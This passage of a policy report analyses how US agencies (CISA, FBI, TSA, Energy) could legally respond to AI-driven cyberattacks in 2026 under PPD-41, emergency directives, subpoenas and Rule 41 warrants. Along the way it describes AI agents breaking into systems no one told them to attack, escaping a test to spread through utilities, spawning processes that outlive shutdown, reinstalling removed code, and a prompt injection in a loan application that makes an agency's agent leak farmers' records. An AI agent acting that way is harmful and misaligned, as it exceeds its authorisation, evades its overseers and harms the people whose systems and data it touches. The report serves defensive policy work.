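ARTEX is a harder case than Exchange because the people using it get in through many different flaws and stolen passwords, so no single update would stop them. But the victims all face attacks that move at a similar speed, connect to some of the same kinds of server, and call for the same precautions. CISA has already issued one set of guidance for all of them, and agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have published similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

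The broader reading is better for deciding whether to form a group. The directive is about managing harm, and fifty victims who need help on the same night compete for the same CISA staff no matter who attacked them. The FBI can still investigate each attacker separately. The broader reading needs a limit, or all of a year's ransomware attacks would count as one incident. Officials could ask whether handling the attacks together would help victims or investigators more than handling them one by one.

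### When nobody ordered the attack

PPD-41 puts the FBI in charge of threat response because a foreign government may be behind a significant incident. When the retailer's AI agent broke into a supplier's system, nobody was behind the intrusion in the usual sense. The FBI would still lead the threat response if such an incident became significant, because the directive doesn't require that a foreign government be suspected.

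This makes sense for the first few hours. A victim can't tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent is in its network, and someone has to find out. Most threat response work, such as collecting evidence and finding other victims, is just as necessary when the attacker is software.

The FBI's position weakens once it establishes that no person wanted a break-in. Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the reported cases, nobody had told the AI agent to hack anything. If there is no crime to investigate, the FBI may find it harder to get a search warrant for the AI agent's records.

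Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing on December 2 that these incidents still "trace back to human decisions". People chose the agents' goals, gave them passwords and supervised the tests. He is right that there is usually somebody to question, but a person who set up a test carelessly is a different kind of suspect from a spy, and may also be the one who can switch the agent off.

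A coordination group would want the AI developer's help while the FBI was still deciding whether the developer had done something wrong. In the Exchange case, Microsoft had made the faulty software, but it could meet with officials because other people were attacking its customers. A developer whose own agent is the attacker shouldn't see the FBI's evidence about itself. The group could put the developer's engineers on a separate call about stopping the agent and keep them out of discussions of the investigation.

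### Whether CISA should be able to give orders

Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks the response needs a stronger leader. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, he imagines an attack in 2030 that cuts off power, banking, flights and phones at the same time. Hospitals, banks and telephone companies all depend on electricity, so CISA and the Department of Energy would have to work closely together. But CISA has no clear power to direct other departments, and Faulhaber regards the coordination group as an informal forum.

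He expects an AI-driven attack on several sectors to disrupt communications too, so officials might be unable to hold the calls they normally use to reach agreement. He proposes an operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and state and local officials would sit together. He also wants a lead agency with more authority, such as CISA. He writes that recent smaller attacks exposed weak coordination and leadership, but he doesn't say which attacks.

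PPD-41 takes the opposite approach, and there are good reasons for it. FBI agents work under the Attorney General and need a judge's permission for many searches. If CISA could order them to hand over evidence or drop a lead, CISA could spoil a prosecution without being answerable for the result. The Department of Energy knows more than CISA about restarting a power grid. When criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down in May 2021, the White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response because the most urgent problem was a fuel shortage.

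The president can also already settle any dispute between these agencies. But the system lacks a quick way to settle overnight disputes that are too small to wake the president for, such as a disagreement over six engineers. Giving CISA command would provide one, but CISA would need enough experienced people to make good decisions about other agencies' work, and it is currently struggling to staff its own.

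A narrower change would get most of the benefit. The president could let the lead agency for each line of effort assign tasks, with deadlines, to the group's other members. An agency would have to do the work unless its head personally objected to the White House within an hour. Agencies would keep their legal powers but could no longer stall by not replying.

Faulhaber's operations centre is a good idea whichever agency leads. It doesn't need a new law, and PPD-41 already allows agency heads to lend each other control of staff. The centre would need radios or satellite phones, since people in one room still have to reach the utilities.

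### Who is in charge at the end of 2026

On paper, PPD-41 still decides who leads. In practice, several White House projects have spread responsibility for AI and cyber attacks among other people.

President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society (Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, Semafor).

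*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes domestic technology and economic policy. His office would lead intelligence support in a significant incident. Holding both jobs could let him warn AI companies about a threat and tell the intelligence agencies what the companies were seeing. It could also make companies nervous about how much they were telling the country's spy chief.

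CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may be taking part privately. But the task force's stated job overlaps with CISA's, and a water company with AI agents in its network shouldn't have to guess which to call. It should call CISA or the FBI, because PPD-41 gives those two agencies, and not the task force, the job of responding.

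The confusion began before the task force existed. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, CISA played a secondary role in the administration's response, and the National Cyber Director's office led the early calls with companies. An industry source told Axios that the cuts at CISA and doubts about its future had made it harder to know whom to share threat information with.

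CISA has kept a role in some areas. The June executive order made CISA, Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for the arrangement that gives officials early access to advanced AI models (White House). CISA also helps with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

#### CISA's staff and leadership

CISA's larger problem is a lack of people. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs and said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". By September, some 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). Even if all of them had started the next day, more than half of the promised jobs would still have been unfilled.

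The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, writes that the administration also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed a further budget cut of $700 million. New employees can learn to examine a server faster than they can learn which officials at other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, can be reached outside working hours.

Nick Andersen has been CISA's acting director. Trump's nominee for the permanent post, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his confirmation hearing in November (Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

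CISA is trying to use its existing staff more carefully. In October it set out a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it gave staff an internal plan for dealing quickly with major threats. The plan, which borrows terms from military and intelligence planning, describes what senior officials need to know about the main risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

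The next day, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) described a memo, possibly the same document, in which Andersen told senior leaders to consider the agency's new priorities in every decision. A leader with one spare team and two victims asking for help needs that kind of guidance. PPD-41 also requires agencies to plan for incidents that exceed their normal capacity, and a half-staffed agency will reach that limit sooner.

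#### The FBI takes a larger part

Late on November 25, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. Five days later, the FBI launched Countershift, a programme to help organisations prepare for AI-driven attacks.

The FBI's Countershift program runs until March 1 and involves all 55 field offices, with expertise from CISA and the National Security Agency (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*). Much of what it offers, such as advice on securing AI systems and on working through an outage, is the kind of help CISA exists to give. PPD-41 doesn't prevent the FBI from giving it, because the directive covers the response to incidents, not preparation for them.

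The FBI has offices across the country and CISA is short of staff, so the arrangement may reach more companies. Most businesses deal with their local FBI office only after an attack, Caputo writes, and knowing an agent beforehand could save an hour when one happens. But some companies will be more reluctant to show their weaknesses to a law enforcement agency than to CISA. The FBI also can't replace CISA in a large attack, because FBI agents will be busy investigating.

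#### Leiserson's testimony

Nick Leiserson testified at the December 2 House hearing. He worked in the Office of the National Cyber Director and now leads the cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to illustrate the problems facing the country, and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions".

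He told the subcommittees that until the CIRCIA reporting rule takes effect, the government may see attacks on private companies only in a "soda straw way", a small part at a time, according to White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. If officials have heard about only three of fifty related intrusions, they can't add up the total harm to judge whether to form a coordination group.

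Leiserson also said the government "needs to stand in" for organisations that can't afford to respond on their own. In the utilities case, the larger electric companies could hire an incident response firm that night. A town water system with two technicians probably couldn't and would need CISA to send someone. PPD-41 assigns CISA that job, but only Congress can fund the staff to do it.

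## Ordering federal agencies to secure their networks

Unlike a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, CISA can give orders to most civilian agencies. An emergency directive requires them to act at once against a specific threat, such as attackers exploiting a flaw in one product. A binding operational directive sets a standing requirement, such as how quickly agencies must install security updates.

### What an emergency directive can require

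CISA needs only a reasonable suspicion of a substantial threat to issue an emergency directive, so it doesn't have to wait for a break-in or work out whether AI is involved. A credible report that attackers are trying to exploit a new flaw in federal servers could be enough.

CISA can tell an agency to list its affected systems, install an update, save logs, cancel passwords or unplug a server. The agency's own staff carry out the order, so CISA doesn't take control of the machines.

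The U.S. Code also limits how CISA uses this power. An emergency directive must include its reasons and duration. It must use the least intrusive means that will secure the systems, for the shortest practicable time. By February 1 each year, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on these actions, according to the statute's text in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber laws and policies.

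The Secretary can also authorise the use of CISA's own intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect an agency's systems if a threat is imminent and a directive probably wouldn't get a timely response. These tools inspect traffic entering and leaving federal networks and can block connections to known hostile addresses.

That power seems well suited to stopping AI agents, which might finish an attack before the agency's staff have read an order. But the Secretary must first decide personally to use it, conclude that the threat outweighs any harm from intervening, and notify the White House budget office and the agency's leaders. The tools may also miss agents that connect from an address nobody has flagged. CISA should draft the notices in advance and decide who will contact the Secretary at night, because these steps could otherwise take longer than the attack.

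### Which of the breached bodies CISA can order to act

CISA has no authority over national security systems or the most sensitive military and intelligence systems. A payroll or personnel system doesn't become a national security system merely because a military or intelligence mission depends on it.

Other officials have authority over the excluded systems. The director of the National Security Agency can issue similar directives for national security systems, a power that President Biden granted in January 2022. The Secretary of Defense oversees security for the military's other excluded systems, and the Director of National Intelligence does so for the intelligence agencies.

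Title 44 applies only to the executive branch, so Congress and the federal courts secure their own networks. States are separate governments, and the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress can't order their officials to carry out a federal programme. Private companies aren't agencies either, though a contract can require a company to follow a directive on systems it runs for the government.

These rules divide the federal bodies that disclosed breaches in autumn 2026 as follows.

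| Body | Can CISA order it to act? | Who directs the excluded systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, Transportation | Yes, apart from any national security systems | National Security Agency |
| Treasury, Justice | Yes for most systems, but not those that carry classified or intelligence work | National Security Agency; Director of National Intelligence |
| FBI, which is part of Justice | For its ordinary office systems, but not its intelligence or classified ones | National Security Agency; Director of National Intelligence |
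| Defense | In practice, no | Secretary of Defense; National Security Agency |
| CIA, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | In practice, no | Director of National Intelligence; National Security Agency |
| Federal courts | No | The courts themselves |

For several of these bodies, whether CISA can order repairs depends on which system the attackers entered. For example, it could order the FBI to repair a public website but not a network that carries intelligence.

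The Defense and CIA rows reflect both the statute and how CISA uses its power. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 19-02* (2019) exempted the Defense Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by name. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) exempts only "certain systems" that the military and intelligence agencies operate. Somebody could therefore argue that an ordinary Pentagon office system is within CISA's reach, but the Pentagon can give the order itself and avoid that dispute during an attack.

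If AI agents used one flaw to enter the networks of the Department of Agriculture, the federal courts and the Pentagon on the same night, CISA could order only the Department of Agriculture to disconnect the affected software. It would have to persuade the courts to disconnect theirs and rely on the Secretary of Defense to give the order at the Pentagon.

### Emergency Directive 26-03, hour by hour

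On February 25, 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to secure Cisco SD-WAN systems, which manage the connections between an organisation's offices. Attackers were already exploiting these systems on federal networks. One flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and could let an outsider gain administrator access without a password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* (2026).

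The attackers were also using an older flaw, first catalogued in 2022, and aimed to gain and keep "root" access, meaning complete control of the system. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security warnings, describes this in *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

CISA set deadlines for agencies to inventory and update their Cisco SD-WAN systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, gave cloud companies their instructions in *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026).

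| Eastern time | Step |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, February 25 | CISA issues the directive |
| Wednesday, 5:55 p.m. | FedRAMP publishes its instructions to cloud companies |
| Thursday morning | WaterISAC urges water utilities to take the same steps voluntarily |
| Thursday, 11:59 p.m. | Agencies must have sent CISA a list of affected systems |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Agencies and cloud companies must have installed Cisco's updates |
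| Wednesday, March 11 | CISA adds further actions and a report on logs |
| Monday, March 23 | The last reporting deadline |

An agency that first heard of the directive at 6 p.m. on Wednesday had 30 hours to finish its list and 47 hours to install the updates. Its network team would spend the first night finding out which offices used the equipment and whether a contractor ran any of it. On Thursday, before installing the updates, the team would save logs and copies of the affected systems, because updating and restarting equipment can erase traces of an intruder.

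An update also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so after installing it, agencies had to search for signs of a break-in and rebuild any equipment where they found that an intruder had gained root access.

Cloud companies had to reply to FedRAMP even if they had no Cisco SD-WAN equipment. This saved dozens of agencies from each having to ask the same company the same question.

CISA did all of this during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security that had begun on February 14. The staff still working weren't being paid. On March 11, CISA (2026) told agencies to report the steps they had taken to send it their logs through a central warehouse. Investigators could use the warehouse to look for the same intruder at several agencies.

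The inventory is the step most likely to go wrong, because an agency can't update equipment it doesn't know it has. The Government Accountability Office's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 large civilian agencies had fully met the White House budget office's requirements for listing networked devices. Another seven had no inventory two years after the deadline. The requirements cover devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment, so agencies may know more about their Cisco systems. But AI agents can also break into a network through an unlisted building controller.

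### Deadlines based on risk

Emergency directives deal with one threat at a time. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, sets deadlines for fixing every known flaw in civilian agencies' software. One reason CISA gave is that attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw after the software's maker publishes an update.

The directive makes agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

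- Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which records flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- Would the attackers gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to every question except the first, which depends on how an agency has set up its own network. The combination of answers determines the deadline. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows this in a 16-row table, which reduces to five rules.

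| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Listed flaws that give total control, if attackers can automate the attack or reach the system over the internet |
| 3 days | Listed flaws that give partial control, if attackers can do both; unlisted flaws that give total control, if attackers can do both |
| 14 days | All other listed flaws; unlisted flaws in internet-facing systems, if attackers can either automate the attack or gain total control, but not both |
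| 60 days | Other unlisted flaws that attackers can reach over the internet or exploit automatically |
| Next major upgrade | Unlisted flaws that attackers can neither reach over the internet nor exploit automatically |

Agencies had until August 7 to update their policies. The deadlines themselves apply from December 7, 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). They were therefore not yet in force during the autumn's AI-assisted attacks.

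Chris Butera of CISA said in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that CISA had chosen three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet the longer deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

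Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic".

### Applying the tests to two flaws

Suppose someone discovers a flaw in the Department of Agriculture's remote-access program. The program is reachable from the internet, and an attacker could automate the whole break-in and gain total control. The flaw isn't on CISA's list because nobody is known to have exploited it. The department has three days to fix it.

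On the first day, the department takes the program off the internet, which moves the deadline to 60 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines can change in this way.

On the second day, CISA learns that attackers are using the flaw and adds it to the list. The deadline goes back to three days, even though the program is still offline, and the department must also check for intruders. That is sensible because AI agents could have got in before anyone disconnected the program.

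The second flaw is in a program that Transportation Department staff use to book meeting rooms. Only people on the internal network can reach the program, and an attacker could read some bookings but not take control. Exploiting the flaw takes skilled guesswork that an ordinary script can't reliably repeat. Nobody has exploited it, so the fix can wait for the next major upgrade, which might be years away.

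If AI agents become able to do that guesswork reliably, the agency must fix the flaw within 60 days, even though the booking program hasn't changed.

If AI agents could do the same for every flaw, agencies could not leave any of them until an upgrade. The large agency in CISA's study would have to fix the 60 percent of flaws it had expected to postpone. FedRAMP already tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence that attackers can't. CISA should expect to revise many of its published answers as AI models improve. If it falls behind, agencies will keep postponing repairs that have become urgent.

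### How well agencies obey

The best evidence on whether agencies comply with such orders is an inspector general's report on an earlier directive. In December 2024, CISA told agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud services by June 2025. Of 102 civilian agencies, 88 missed the deadline, and 78 still hadn't complied by February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

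These figures count every agency that failed to adopt all the required settings, so an agency that missed one is counted the same as an agency that ignored the whole order. But some of the missing settings were important, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Without it, an AI agent with a stolen password may be able to log in as an employee.

The Homeland Security inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time. Federal law requires agencies to obey the directives, but CISA can't punish an agency that doesn't. Its 2021 directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

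The White House has more power, because its budget office can restrict an agency's technology spending and the president can dismiss most agency heads. But cutting the technology budget of an agency that can't afford to replace its old servers would make the problem worse.

Agencies face no automatic penalty for ignoring the deadlines, but cloud companies could lose their federal customers. FedRAMP will let companies that aren't ready for its matching rules on December 7 work under a correction plan until March 7, 2027. After that, it will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't follow the rules.

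Agencies have also struggled to meet deadlines much longer than three days. Auditors sampled seven systems at the Internal Revenue Service and found that six still had critical flaws after the required 30 days, according to *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (O'Bannon, 2026). That sample is too small to judge the whole service or the rest of the government.

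Private organisations aren't obviously better. CISA officials cited a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

Stronger penalties would help where an agency's leaders have ignored an order, but not where the agency lacks technicians. Agencies told GAO that technical limits, scarce resources and competing priorities had delayed their device inventories. The White House could tell these cases apart by requiring the head of an agency to explain every missed three-day deadline within a day. CISA could then send a team to an agency that needed people, while an agency with no good excuse would have to answer to the president's staff.

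CISA also needs to know which agencies have fixed their systems. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which monitors agency networks, dates from 2012. GAO found that some agencies still hadn't fully adopted it because they lacked guidance.

### Switching off an agency's own AI agents

CISA could probably order an agency to isolate or switch off its own AI agents. Suppose the Department of Agriculture uses an agent to process farm loans, and someone hides an instruction in an application that makes the agent send other farmers' financial records to an outside address. The agent would clearly threaten the department's information, and stopping it would be a lawful action on the department's own system.

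In December 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the SolarWinds software that Russian hackers had tampered with. That order is a good precedent for how CISA could treat a compromised AI agent.

If the agent ran on an AI developer's servers instead of the department's, CISA would still address the order to the department, which could cancel the agent's passwords and cut its connection to the loan records. These steps would not affect the developer's other customers.

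The department might object that an agent with a valid login did nothing unauthorised. CISA could answer that the department authorised the agent only to process loans. It could also treat the agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions as a vulnerability. Either argument should work if the agent is leaking records, but CISA couldn't use them to switch off an agent merely for giving farmers bad advice, since that isn't an information security problem.

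CISA must also use the least intrusive means. If blocking the agent's internet access would stop the leak, CISA should order that before ordering the department to shut the agent down. An order to switch off every AI agent in the civilian government would be hard to justify unless they all shared a dangerous weakness with no narrower remedy. Some of those agents may be watching for intruders, and switching them off during an attack would help the attackers.

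An order only to turn off the agent could fail, because the agent may have started other programs that keep running, or whoever hijacked it may still be able to use its passwords. CISA should tell the agency to stop the agent, cancel every password it holds, look for anything it started and save the record of its actions. Staff also need a way to process loans by hand until the agent is safe to use again.

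### Three days against a three-hour intrusion

A three-day deadline can prevent an intrusion, because attackers often exploit a flaw days or weeks after it becomes public. It is too slow to stop an intruder who is already inside the network and needs only three hours to gain an administrator's access.

In 2024, attackers broke into a federal agency by using a flaw that the agency hadn't fixed in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and other location data. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that the agency's response plans were also outdated and untested, which delayed outside help.

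The attackers entered one server on July 11, 2024, eleven days after the flaw became public, and a second on July 24. CISA added the flaw to its list on July 15 and gave agencies until August 5 to fix it, so the victim agency could have met the deadline and still had both servers breached.

The new directive would probably have required agencies to fix the flaw within three days, even before CISA listed it, because attackers could reach the server over the internet, automate the attack and take full control. Against such attackers, a three-day deadline is a large improvement on a three-week one, and an agency that met it would have kept them out of both servers.

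AI weakens the case for a three-day deadline by shortening the time before the first attack. If AI agents can study an update and start exploiting the flaw it fixes on the day the update is released, many agencies will still be vulnerable when the attacks begin. Butera rejected a 24-hour deadline because agencies might not meet it, which is a fair reason for a longer limit but doesn't change how fast attackers will move. Agencies should treat three days as the maximum, as the directive instructs, and fix internet-facing systems on the first day.

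Wiley also points out that the directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no update or that attackers are using before CISA has listed them. In those cases, CISA would need to issue an emergency directive telling agencies to disconnect the affected systems.

CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws is also too slow once AI agents are inside a network. As Inside Privacy describes it, an agency has two hours after CISA lists a flaw to decide whether it needs an urgent response. The agency starts containing affected systems between six and 24 hours after the listing, studies the evidence on the second day and reports on the third. The guidance delays containment partly to avoid destroying evidence or alerting the intruder. Those are good reasons to wait when a spy has been in the network for months, but the agency should disconnect the server first when AI agents are copying records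 by the minute. It can preserve the evidence in the server's memory by leaving the server switched on.

CISA could issue a binding operational directive as a standing order that every civilian agency have someone on duty at all hours who may isolate a server without asking permission. Agencies would then have the authority to act before CISA had heard about an attack. The directive could also require them to test each month how long it takes to isolate a server.

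## Acting on networks the government does not control

CISA's directives bind only federal agencies. In the case of the eleven utilities, the control rooms belong to towns and power companies, the model belongs to an AI developer, and the attackers may be connecting through a hijacked router in a dentist's office. To act on any of these machines, officials need the owner's consent, a court order or a law that covers the owner's industry.

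### Help for owners who ask

Federal technicians who have the owner's consent don't need a warrant. Title 6 of the U.S. Code lets CISA give technical help to companies and state governments that request it. The owner agrees to what the team may examine, and the team works on site or remotely. The FBI's Cyber Action Team can deploy within hours, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity of the United States Posture* (2024).

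Some victims never ask CISA for help. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline on May 7, 2021, the company called the FBI and hired a private response firm. Four days later CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that the company hadn't contacted his agency. He didn't think it would have contacted CISA if the FBI hadn't brought the agency in.

Two recent programmes offer small organisations help before they are attacked. Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that began in Texas in August 2026, uses technology companies to help protect water systems. The National Cyber Director's office and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversee it to "find out what works" (Starks (2026), in *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*). In October the government launched free cybersecurity help for rural hospitals (Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver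 free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). A pilot in one state can test a method, but it does not help most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems.

AI agents can attack more victims in one night than CISA has staff to send. CISA's ability to help also depends on Congress keeping the agency open. In February 2026, Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, warned Congress that a shutdown would strain the agency's response to cyber attacks. A shutdown began three days later and lasted until April 30, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

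A utility that wants federal help during a three-hour intrusion should agree on the terms and set up remote access for CISA's staff beforehand, because otherwise its lawyers will be reviewing the agreement while the AI agents are attacking its network.

### Finding the owner of a vulnerable device

CISA can't offer help to an owner it can't identify. Its analysts may find a vulnerable industrial controller by searching the internet and still see only the device's internet address. The internet provider knows which customer uses the address, but federal privacy law generally bars it from telling the government without a legal order.

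Congress gave CISA a way around this in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2021. CISA can subpoena the provider for the customer's identity so that it can warn the owner, which CISA's *Subpoena Process* calls a "narrow purpose". The device must be of a kind commonly used for work related to critical infrastructure. Home computers and home routers don't count. CISA has a separate subpoena power under CIRCIA, for victims who fail to report.

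CISA's lawyers and privacy staff review each subpoena request. Under CISA's *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2023), staff must also coordinate the request with the FBI, and they follow up if the FBI hasn't answered within 72 hours. If a provider refuses to comply, the Justice Department decides whether to take the provider to court.

CISA issued 47 of these subpoenas in 2021, according to its *Privacy Review of Admin Subpoena Procedures* (2023), and 122 in 2022, covering 544 devices. Including follow-ups from 2021, CISA warned 177 critical infrastructure organisations about 423 devices in 2022, according to its *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023). Of those organisations, 109 never replied. Later scans suggested that the owners had fixed 116 of the 423 devices (27 percent), though a device can disappear from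 a scan for other reasons.

The warnings are worth sending because about a quarter of them lead to a repair, but the subpoena procedure is far too slow for a live attack. AI agents can run the same internet search as CISA and start breaking in at once. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices, so a flaw in 10,000 controllers would take at least 500 subpoenas, about four times the total for 2022. In that situation, CISA should ask internet providers to forward a warning to their customers, which they can do without revealing anyone's name.

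CISA also can't use the subpoena to find out who is behind an account with an AI developer, because the power is for identifying the owners of vulnerable devices. The FBI would have to get that information through a criminal investigation.

### Removing malicious code with a warrant

If an owner ignores the warning or never receives it, the FBI can ask a judge for permission to enter the machine and remove the attackers' code.

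A federal magistrate judge can normally authorise a search only in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. The FBI must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will find evidence of a crime or something else the rule lets it seize. It must also make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners, but it can do so after the search.

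The FBI used a warrant of this kind in April 2021, after the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The attackers had installed "web shells", small programs that let them return to a server, and hundreds of American servers still had them. With approval from a federal court in Houston, the FBI connected through the web shells, copied them as evidence and sent a command that made each server delete its web shell.

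The Justice Department announced the operation on April 13, six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. The FBI hadn't installed Microsoft's update or looked for other malicious code, so attackers could return to any server whose owner did nothing.

In January 2024 the department announced a similar operation against a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that attackers control as a group. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had used hundreds of American home and small-office routers to disguise its attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the botnet's code from the routers and blocked their connection to the hackers. The block on each router lasted only until its owner restarted it.

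Both clean-ups worked because the attackers had left similar code on many machines and the FBI had time to test a command for removing it. AI agents that log in with stolen passwords may leave nothing to delete. AI agents could also write different code for each victim, or detect when the FBI removes their code and reinstall it within minutes. Human attackers already resist such operations. When the FBI disabled another Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide in September 2024, the hackers tried and failed to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic.

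The law firm Steptoe doubts that American courts can approve cyber operations with the necessary speed and technical expertise. But federal rules already allow warrants by telephone, and making sure that a command won't cut off a clinic's internet connection probably takes longer than getting a judge's approval. The FBI could prepare by testing removal commands for ARTEX and similar frameworks now and keeping draft warrant applications ready.

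The problem is harder when nobody intended the attack. The rule on five or more districts applies only when the FBI is investigating the crime of damaging computers by hacking. If AI agents escaped from a test and spread through several utilities by themselves, the FBI may be unable to show that this crime occurred, and it would then have to ask each utility for permission.

### Orders from a sector's regulator

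Regulators can give orders to some private owners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, oversees pipeline security. Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets it issue a security directive without public comment if it decides that transportation security requires one immediately. The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

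Before the Colonial attack, TSA relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. Its first directive took effect on May 28, 2021, three weeks after the attack, and covered about 100 companies. The companies had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, which TSA later extended to 24. They also had to appoint someone officials could reach at any hour and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days.

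A second directive, in July 2021, ordered specific protections against ransomware. Companies complained that some of the measures didn't suit pipeline equipment. A year later, TSA rewrote the directive to specify the results it wanted and let companies choose how to achieve them.

TSA's power suits an AI-driven attack fairly well, because TSA doesn't have to establish who the attacker is or whether a person is directing the attack. If its lawyers had a draft ready, TSA could order pipeline companies to disconnect a particular remote-access program within hours. But the complaints of 2021 suggest that an order written in a hurry could be flawed, and a flawed order could stop a pipeline that the attackers hadn't touched.

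Other regulators have emergency powers with more conditions. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order electric companies to take emergency measures for up to 15 days, and can renew the order if the president approves the renewal. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue orders to protect people from an imminent danger to their drinking water if state and local authorities haven't acted.

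Congress wrote both laws with human attackers in mind. The electricity law covers an electronic "malicious act", electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The water law covers threatened terrorist attacks, other intentional acts and contamination. Suppose an AI agent told only to test a water system's security shuts off a pump by mistake. The agency could act if contaminated water was likely to enter the pipes, but otherwise a lawyer could argue that nobody had committed an intentional act. If the agent made the same kind of mistake at a power company, officials would have to decide whether a mistake can be malicious. They shouldn't have to do that during a blackout, and Congress could resolve the question in advance by adding a few words on automated systems to each law.

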